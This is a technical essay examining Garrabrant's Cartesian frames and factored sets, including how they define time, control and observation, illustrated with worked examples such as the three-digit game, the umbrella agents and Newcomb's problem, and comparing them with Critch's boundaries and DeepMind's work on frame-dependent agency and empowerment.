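Garrabrant's theorems hold for any chain of successively finer partitions a modeller chooses, even one that doesn't follow the order of events. This is probably the most damaging objection, and he doesn't raise it.

The three-digit game shows how little the theorems require. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Suppose someone lists the digits backwards and externalises the third digit first. Any two of Yosef's eight rows belong to the same group if they lead to the same third digit against each of Zoe's four strategies. The two rows that always end in 0 form a group, and so do the two that always end in 1. The other four rows each produce a different pattern of third digits across Zoe's strategies, so each forms its own group.

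Yosef's plan has to name a row from each of the six groups. He has a real choice only in the two larger groups, where he picks the first digit, so he has 2 × 2 = 4 plans. If the environment picks the group that always ends in 0, the possible results are these:

| Yosef's first digit | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |

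The group that always ends in 1 gives the same table with the last digit changed. The four single-row groups leave Yosef nothing to decide and produce a constant column for each of the eight numbers. Every row of the whole table therefore contains all eight numbers, so Yosef can ensure only W and controls nothing.

He can observe the third digit, because he chooses separately what to do when it is 0 and when it is 1. He can't observe anything finer, because the columns above overlap. An observable set that contains 000 must also contain 100 and 110, and therefore 010. The four observable sets are the empty set, the numbers that end in 0, the numbers that end in 1, and W.

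If we carry on backwards and externalise the second digit too, all eight rows fall into separate groups and Yosef becomes a bystander. The backward chain gives these totals:

| Digits externalised | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 4 |
| Third and second | 0 | 256 |
| All | 0 | 256 |

In this sequence, Yosef can observe his last digit before he has chosen his first. Control still never rises and observation never falls, as the theorems require, so monotonicity can't identify time.

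Another wrong order, externalising the second digit before the first, is even harder to detect. Zoe can copy Yosef or do the opposite, so two of his rows lead to the same second digit against all her strategies only if they have the same first digit. Externalising the second digit therefore sorts his rows into the same two groups as externalising the first, and yields the same frame. The whole sequence of frames is the same as for the true order, so we can't tell from it that Yosef moved before Zoe.

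Garrabrant's stated aim was to derive time, so the objection that the definition doesn't find the order stands. The definition is still useful once somebody has supplied a clock. "Observable after T" then correctly describes what Yosef can do with Zoe's digit.

His alternative from the November 2020 comments does better. It drops the list of moments and looks for the frontier, the best pairs of what a subagent can choose and what it can observe while choosing. In the backward chain, Yosef chooses nothing and observes one digit after the third digit. The frontier excludes this pair because a bystander also chooses nothing but observes everything. Transposing the table makes Zoe the agent, and the order of the first two digits can then be recovered because she can choose the second while observing the first.

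The frontier isn't a timeline, though. In the frame where only the third digit remains to be chosen, Yosef controls 16 sets, which form eight two-part partitions. One is the third digit, and another is whether the third digit matches the second. He can choose any of the eight while observing the first two digits, and none of them refines another. The frontier therefore has at least eight entries where a timeline would have one, and nothing in it singles out the third digit as what happens next.

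### Time from independent factors

A finite factored set is a finite set together with some partitions of it, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. For example, the set of eight three-digit binary numbers has three factors, one for each digit. The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which part of the partition an element belongs to. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and a partition X is before a partition Y if Y's history includes all of X's.

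Garrabrant shows that orthogonality alone is enough to define the same order. X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If X's history lies within Y's, then anything whose history shares no factors with Y's also shares none with X's. If X's history doesn't lie within Y's, it contains a factor that Y's doesn't, and that factor is orthogonal to Y but not to X.

A coarse partition is never later than a refinement of it, because any factors that determine the refinement also determine the coarse partition. MIRI asked for this property in its preamble. An agent's rough model of the consequences can come before its decision, and the full consequences can come after it.

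Garrabrant notes that a factored set model with two factors is in effect a frame, except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent and which is the environment. The new notion of time can therefore be applied to Yosef's original table, with his strategy as one factor and Zoe's as the other. The first digit depends only on Yosef's strategy, while the second and third depend on both, so the first is strictly before the other two without anyone having to supply a chain. The second and third digits have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other.

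Separating them requires smaller factors. One factor is Yosef's first digit, two more are Zoe's replies to a 0 and to a 1, and the last four are Yosef's replies to the four possible openings. The first digit then has one factor in its history, the second has three, and the third has all seven, which puts the digits in the right order.

The order still depends on which factors someone chooses. For example, the same eight numbers can be factored into the third digit, whether the second digit equals the third, and whether the first equals the second. The third digit then has one factor in its history, the second has two and the first has three, so time runs backwards, from the third digit to the first.

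The objection to frames thus carries over in part, but a choice of factors, unlike a chain of partitions in a frame, can have testable consequences. The paper's main theorem states that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent, and that the same holds for conditional orthogonality. The backward model therefore implies that the third digit is independent of whether it equals the second, which records of many games could refute.

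Sometimes independence alone can establish the order, without any choice of factors. Suppose the blind umbrella agent's records show that the umbrella is independent of the weather, and suppose this is no coincidence. Consider a third partition, "match", which divides outcomes by whether the agent has an umbrella exactly when it rains.

1. The weather and the umbrella are orthogonal, so their histories have no factor in common.
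2. Anyone who knows the umbrella and the match can work out the weather. Each factor in the weather's history must therefore belong to the history of the umbrella or of the match.
3. None of them belongs to the umbrella's, so they all belong to the match's.

The weather is therefore before the match, and by the same argument so is the umbrella. Since the umbrella contributes factors that the weather lacks, the weather is strictly before the match. Garrabrant also reads such results as ranking concepts, with the weather and the umbrella as basic and the match as computed from them.

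The argument starts from an independence, which the three-digit game may not have. With suitable probabilities, the seven factors can produce any distribution over the eight numbers. But so can seven factors in the reverse order, where the third digit comes first, the second depends on it and the first depends on both. Statistics about the digits alone therefore can't distinguish the two models. Garrabrant suggests that one might infer time even without independences if the number of outcomes exceeds the number of binary factors by more than one. This game has eight outcomes and seven factors, so it falls one outcome short.

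Coincidences also cause trouble. If rain and the umbrella each have probability exactly one half, the match is independent of the weather and of the umbrella separately, but no factored set has all three partitions orthogonal to one another. Garrabrant lists this as a major obstacle to one of his intended applications. In 2021 he also didn't know whether a general procedure can decide which facts about order follow from a given list of independences.

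His comparison is fair about what "before" means. In a factored set, "before" is a relation between any two partitions, but in a frame it exists only within a chain that the modeller has written down. The comparison has less support if it means that factored sets can find the order of events from data, because they do so only in favourable cases.

### Observing an event and observing a partition

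The new definition of observation compares three things: what the agent chooses, an event such as rain, and W, which now stands for the partition according to whatever the agent cares about in the world. The agent observes the event relative to W if

- its choice is orthogonal to whether the event holds, and
- its choice is orthogonal to W, given that the event does not hold.

In other words, the agent can't affect whether the event happens, and if the event doesn't happen, the agent can't affect anything it cares about. Garrabrant explains that such an agent can safely assume the event happens, whether or not it does. Transparent Newcomb violates the first condition, and counterfactual mugging violates the second.

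Because this definition names W, it also requires stating which description of the world is being used, which frames left implicit. The prime-testing machine could observe primality under one description but not under another.

We can apply the definition to the informed umbrella agent using three factors: the weather, what the agent does if it rains, and what it does if the sun shines. These have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The agent's choice consists of the last two factors, and W records the weather and whether the agent actually carries an umbrella.

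The informed agent does not observe the event "rain". Its choice has no factor in common with the weather, so it meets the first condition. But it fails the second, because if it doesn't rain, the agent's choice about sunny days decides whether it carries an umbrella, and W records that. It doesn't observe "sun" either, for the same reason.

Under Garrabrant's separate definition for partitions, an agent observes a partition if its choice is orthogonal to the partition and can be split into pieces, one for each part, such that each piece is orthogonal to W outside its own part. The informed agent meets this definition. The piece that decides what to do in rain has no effect on W when the sun shines, and the piece for sun has no effect when it rains. The agent therefore observes the partition {rain, sun}, even though it observes neither event in it.

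This can't happen in a frame, because an agent observes a property exactly when it observes the partition into that property and its complement. The 2020 and 2021 definitions are therefore not equivalent.

The new notion of observing an event has a counterpart in frames, called being powerless outside the event. If we read a frame as a model with two factors, the first condition requires that no column contain worlds both inside and outside the event, and the second requires every column outside the event to be constant. The team definition required this powerlessness of each member. The member who decides about the umbrella in rain therefore observes "rain" in the new sense, although the team does not.

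This makes it easy to compare the old and new counts for the earlier frames:

| Frame | Properties observed, 2020 definition | Events observed, 2021 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 2 | 1 |
| Informed | 4 | 1 |
| Meteor | 8 | 2 |
| All-powerful | 2 | 1 |
| Bystander | 16 | 16 |

In three of the rows, the agent observes only the event that includes every world, which anybody can safely assume. The agent in the meteor frame also observes the event that no meteor strikes. It can plan as if there were no meteor, because if there is one, nothing it decides will matter. It doesn't observe the event that a meteor does strike, because its choices matter when none does. The 2020 definition counted both events as observable. The 2021 definition gives a better answer, but under it, observing an event no longer implies observing its opposite.

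The bystander still observes everything. An agent without a choice can't affect anything, so it can safely assume whatever it likes.

For partitions, the new definition also depends on how one divides up the agent's choice. The informed agent has four options, and a set of four elements has exactly four factorisations. One treats the whole choice as a single factor. The other three use two yes-or-no questions each, taken from these:

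- Does the agent carry the umbrella if it rains?
- Does it carry the umbrella if the sun shines?
- Does it do the same in both cases?

When the weather is a separate factor, the agent observes {rain, sun} only if the other factors are the first two questions. If they are the first and third instead, what the agent does in the sun depends on both of them, so any piece of its choice that is orthogonal to W on sunny days must be trivial. The other piece must be orthogonal to W on rainy days, so it can depend only on the third question, whose answer doesn't determine the agent's choice. If the whole choice is one factor, it can't be split.

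The frame for the informed agent looks the same in all four cases. Under the 2020 definition, the agent observes the weather because the table has a row for every combination of responses. The 2021 definition requires those responses to already be independent parts of the agent, and the modeller has to specify these parts or infer them from something other than the table.

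## What this shows about defining an agent without fixed inputs and outputs

Garrabrant wanted to derive actions, perceptions and their order in time from a table, and he comes closest with actions.

Suppose a speaker says "yes" or "no" to a listener in a room that may be noisy, and each world records what the speaker's mouth does and what the listener hears:

| | Quiet room | Noisy room |
|---|---|---|
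| Say "yes" | Mouths "yes", listener hears "yes" | Mouths "yes", listener hears nothing |
| Say "no" | Mouths "no", listener hears "no" | Mouths "no", listener hears nothing |

The speaker controls the movement. The speaker can prevent the listener from hearing "yes" by saying "no", but can't ensure that the listener hears "yes", because the room may be noisy. If we assume a quiet room, the speaker controls both the movement and whether the listener hears "yes". No later definition depends on which of these we call the output.

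Observation doesn't need an input channel either, because it is a closure property of the agent's options. But the choice of W can bring back part of the older picture, in which the agent is outside the world. The prime-testing machine observes primality only if W leaves out its heat, and leaving out the heat puts some of the machine's workings outside the world. The workings of Alexei, the video-game player, are all outside the world of his game.

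Modelling an agent that persists through time brings back more of the fixed interface. The modeller no longer has to specify sets of input and output symbols, but still has to divide time into steps by supplying a sequence of partitions. This sequence produces the chain of subagents that represents the agent over time.

### Choice as a starting point

Rohin Shah points out that frames take choice as fundamental, so one can't apply them directly to deterministic physical laws. They model what agency looks like "from the inside", and he warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. One of his examples, which he chose for being unnatural, treats the atmosphere as the agent:

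| | Ice sheets melt | Ice sheets stay |
|---|---|---|
| Trap sunlight | Hot | Neutral |
| Let sunlight escape | Neutral | Cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer, and can prevent it from being hot. It controls nothing, because both rows contain the neutral world. But if the description of each world also included whether the atmosphere trapped sunlight, the atmosphere would control that. It has two options only because Shah wrote down two rows, so control in Garrabrant's sense is not evidence that something is an agent.

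The best reply is that every decision theory needs a set of acts before it can rank them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as a step back from evaluating acts to studying the acts themselves. One can read a frame like a list of legal moves in a chess problem, which implies nothing about whether the player's brain is deterministic. This is a good answer for someone who is deliberating, or planning on behalf of an agent. It doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether a trained network, which computes one fixed function, has options in any useful sense.

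Garrabrant's next theory, factored sets, does without choice. AXRP presented it as a way to model how two chess players' moves depend on each other without primitive notions of "belief" or "agency". The theory starts from factors that can vary independently rather than from an agent, but one still has to assume that combinations of factors which never occur are possible.

### A boundary one can move but must still draw

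Emmy, the embedded agent, may have a copy elsewhere that decides whatever she decides. Suppose that she and the copy each turn left or right, and write LR for the world in which she turns left and the copy turns right. If the agent is the program they share, the frame has one column:

| Program's decision | Only column |
|---|---|
| Left | LL |
| Right | RR |

If the agent is Emmy's robot alone, the copy belongs to the environment:

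| | Copy turns left | Copy turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | LL | LR |
| Right | RL | RR |

The program controls 8 of the 16 subsets of W, and the single robot controls 2 of those 8. There is no morphism between the frames in either direction, so Garrabrant's comparison of strength doesn't rank them. Both are legitimate frames, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either as a description of Emmy.

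Functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the function it computes, favours the first table. Andrew Critch doubts that this solves the problem. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) comments that the theory "sort of punts" the question of where to draw boundaries, moving it from physical space into the space of possible algorithms. Two nearly identical programs still have to recognise, or decide, that they count as the same one.

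Cartesian frames let one move the boundary around an agent, which is an advance on models that fix it. Shah notes that people in AI safety had long discussed where to draw this boundary, but he had seen no nice formalisation for comparing the answers. Moving the boundary can lose information, though. In another of his examples, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the worlds record only whether anyone pressed it. As a team, they control whether the button is pressed. Either of them alone can ensure that it is pressed but can't prevent it, because the other might press it. One can't recover the team's frame from their two individual frames, because those would look the same if a third person, Charlie, could also press the button. One could recover it if the worlds recorded who pressed the button.

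### Adding probabilities and goals

A frame contains neither probabilities nor goals, so it can't represent whether an agent is likely to succeed or is trying to succeed. Garrabrant and colleagues leave both to future work. A probability measure over environments would let them state that an agent maximises expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add, because one can already replace worlds with numbers, as in the snack example.

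Newcomb's problem suggests that the additions will not be neutral. It resembles transparent Newcomb, except that you can't see into the box that may hold $1 million. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to illustrate a decision matrix, with a column for each state of the opaque box:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

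Let p be the probability of the first column. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. If we instead make the perfect predictor's rule part of the environment, there is only one column, in which taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. By the same calculation, taking one box is now better.

The choice of E has therefore settled a dispute in decision theory before anyone supplies a probability. One could instead let p depend on the row, but that requires more than a measure over environments. Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, makes the general point that the main problem of decision theory is how to think of the world as a function of your actions, and that dividing the world into agent and environment does this. Adding probabilities and utilities would therefore make choosing the right boundary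 more important.

### A proof about one's own choice

The set W also causes trouble when an agent is uncertain about arithmetic. An agent that wonders whether 91 is prime seems to need some worlds in which it is and some in which it isn't. But 91 is 7 × 13, so in a complete history where 91 was prime, nobody could arrange 91 pebbles in seven rows of thirteen. If W leaves out such worlds, the model can't represent the agent's uncertainty, but if W includes them, someone has to decide what each option would lead to there. The prime-testing machine avoided this problem because it received its number from the environment, which could have supplied a different one.

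Ordinary logic doesn't help fill in the impossible entries. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* explains that "if B then C" is true for every C when B is false, so an agent can derive absurd consequences from anything it has ruled out. An agent that maximises money may therefore take $5 when it could have had $10.

The puzzle "agent simulates predictor" shows how this affects inputs. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs. One program searches for proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other searches for proofs up to a certain length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about such programs is true.

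The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that one yields $1,000,000, and so on downwards. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

If the agent has ZFC, it can prove that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it will. It can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and collects the money.

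If the agent has Peano arithmetic and the predictor has ZFC, the agent can retrace the predictor's whole search. There are two cases:

- If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
- If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000, and takes both.

The predictor can prove all of this, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent ends up $999,000 poorer than the other agent even though it can search further. One could defend it, since Peano arithmetic can't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but it treats the result of the predictor's search as fixed when that result depends on how the agent would respond.

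A simplified frame shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the predictor shows the agent a correct proof of what the agent will do, if there is one. The two columns differ in which proof the predictor tries first:

| Agent's policy | Tries "one box" first | Tries "both boxes" first |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Shows "one", agent takes one | Shows "one", agent takes one |
| Always take both | Shows "both", agent takes both | Shows "both", agent takes both |
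| Do what the proof concludes | Shows "one", agent takes one | Shows "both", agent takes both |
| Do the opposite | Shows no proof | Shows no proof |

Each column contains worlds with different proofs, so by the column lemma the agent can't observe which proof it receives. It can ensure that the proof concludes "one" by always taking one box, and prevent this by always taking both. The agent therefore controls what the proof concludes, even though the proof arrives like an input. Garrabrant similarly wrote in November 2020 that some details of such a proof are not "true inputs". He added that the proof must compress the agent's own deliberation, or the agent couldn't understand it.

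The frame therefore classifies the proof correctly, but only for someone who already knows which proof goes with which policy. An agent that is still working this out may consider a world in which it sees a proof of "one" and takes both boxes, which the table omits because it is impossible. Letting W include every world the agent hasn't yet ruled out, and deleting worlds as it reasons, would be the updateful view that Garrabrant had rejected. He worried that frames were too updateless to fit well with logical uncertainty, and called the connection a major open problem.

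### Boundaries that leak

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) discusses cell membranes, skin, firewalls and national borders, which separate a living system from its surroundings in a way that isn't entirely that system's own subjective judgement. Critch cites Cartesian frames and calls their boundary "almost exactly the same concept". But he also wants to include systems that hardly act as agents, such as a country with a divided government, and boundaries that can bend and leak over time. He thinks frames assume a fixed boundary, though one could extend them. Any single frame does have a fixed boundary. Externalising moves the boundary from one frame to the next, but it only transfers whole choices.

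In Part 3a, Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the future depends on the past only through the present. He divides each state of the world into four:

- the viscera, which is the inside of the system,
- the active boundary, through which the system influences its surroundings,
- the passive boundary, through which the surroundings influence the system, and
- the environment.

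He then defines two kinds of leak using conditional mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another when a third is already known. Infiltration is information that gets from the environment into the viscera and the active boundary without passing through the passive boundary. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak outwards. The boundary is perfect if both are zero. A rule that predicts the system's decisions from the system's state alone can be exactly right only if there is no infiltration.

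Critch describes this as a lot like a Cartesian frame extended in time, with the agent split into viscera and boundary, and says the two parts of the boundary could be called "input" and "output". This brings back the interface, but one can now measure how well it fits instead of assuming a perfect fit. Garrabrant had hoped for approximate notions of this sort. To get them, Critch must start with a clock and a probability distribution, and his measures can be used to evaluate a proposed boundary but not to generate one.

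Garrabrant replied to Critch that a boundary divides up objects, whereas a frame factors the set of possible states. Three cells, each either on or off, have eight possible states. A boundary might put the first cell inside and the other two outside. One could also treat whether the first two cells match as the inside, and the states of the second and third cells as the outside. This inside and outside also vary independently and together determine the state of all three cells, but the inside is no longer an object. There are 840 ways to factor eight states into a part with two values and a part with four, and only three of them separate one cell from the other two.

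Garrabrant wants this generality because a gene, a meme or an algorithm isn't a set of atoms with a clear boundary. Frames in this sense are stricter than those of 2020, because each combination of inside and outside is a different state. In the 2020 version, different combinations could produce the same world, as in the informed umbrella frame, which has eight cells but only four worlds. Garrabrant also reports that factored sets had largely been an attempt to discover "the one true underlying factorization", and that he no longer thought things would be so simple. If no such factorisation exists, we can't expect a theory to derive a unique division into agent and environment, so it is less of a flaw that frames leave the choice open.

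### Reference frames and reinforcement learning

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta reached a similar position from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that one can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

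- where its boundary lies,
- what counts as the source of its actions,
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and
- which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of doing so, unless some further principle rules that goal out. A policy that assigns an action to each input can count as adaptive, because its output changes, or as fixed, because it is a single function. Garrabrant made nearly the same point about carrying an umbrella exactly when it rains. The paper doesn't cite Cartesian frames, although it also uses the word "frame". It draws on earlier work on agent boundaries and on causal models of agents.

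The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of reference frames to later work. A Cartesian frame could supply the boundary but not the goals. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of commitments arbitrary. That seems too strong for boundaries if Critch's measures work, since some boundaries leak much less than others.

A second paper from largely the same group has a theorem that resembles Garrabrant's result that no property is both controlled and observed. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, begin with a fixed interface, a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations with at least two members each. They don't cite Cartesian frames either. Their basic quantity is directed information, which for two sequences X and Y of length n is

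I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

Directed information from X to Y is a sum over time steps, where each term measures how much the X's so far reveal about the next Y, beyond what earlier Y's revealed. The paper generalises this measure to any two stretches of time. Empowerment is the largest directed information from actions to observations that any agent in a given set achieves. Plasticity is the largest directed information from observations to actions that any environment in a given set produces.

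An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, because swapping actions and observations turns one quantity into the other. Transposing a frame in Garrabrant's work likewise swaps the agent and the environment. By the trade-off theorem, the sum of one agent's empowerment and plasticity in one environment, measured over the same two intervals of time, can't exceed the most information that its actions or its observations could carry, whichever is smaller.

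For example, suppose there are two rounds, each with two possible actions and two possible observations, so the limit is 2 bits. The agent tosses a coin to pick its first action, and its second action repeats the first observation. The environment tosses a coin to pick the first observation, and the second observation repeats the agent's first action. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment and 1 bit of plasticity, which add up to the limit, so it couldn't have more of one without less of the other.

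Garrabrant's theorem applies to single properties and does not limit the total amount of control and observation. In this example, the agent responds to the first observation and influences the second, so what it observes never overlaps with what it controls. Both results allow an agent to alternate between control and observation. Abel and colleagues note that the tension between the two may ease when one looks at different intervals.

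The two accounts disagree about an agent that always does the same thing. It has zero plasticity, because nothing it observes affects its actions, whereas the corresponding agent in a frame, the bystander, observes everything. Plasticity is closer to the ordinary idea of responsiveness. The accounts largely agree about a deterministic environment, which gives every agent zero plasticity. In a frame with one column, the agent can likewise observe only properties that hold in all the worlds in the table or in none.

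Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, numbered from 0 to n. Each has a light and a lever, and in room i the lever works with probability i/n. Otherwise chance decides. In room 0, the mouse has no influence over the light and can learn the most from it, and in room n it has complete control. As a simplified frame for a single moment, a room in between looks like this:

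| | Lever works | Chance turns it on | Chance turns it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set lever to on | On | On | Off |
| Set lever to off | Off | On | Off |

The mouse can't ensure that the light is on, because of the last column, and can't observe whether it is on, because the first column is mixed. Every room from 1 to n − 1 has the same table, whether the lever works one time in a hundred or ninety-nine times in a hundred, but plasticity and empowerment change gradually from room to room. To define them, Abel and colleagues need the probabilities that frames leave out, and must also specify in advance that the lever is an action and the light an observation.
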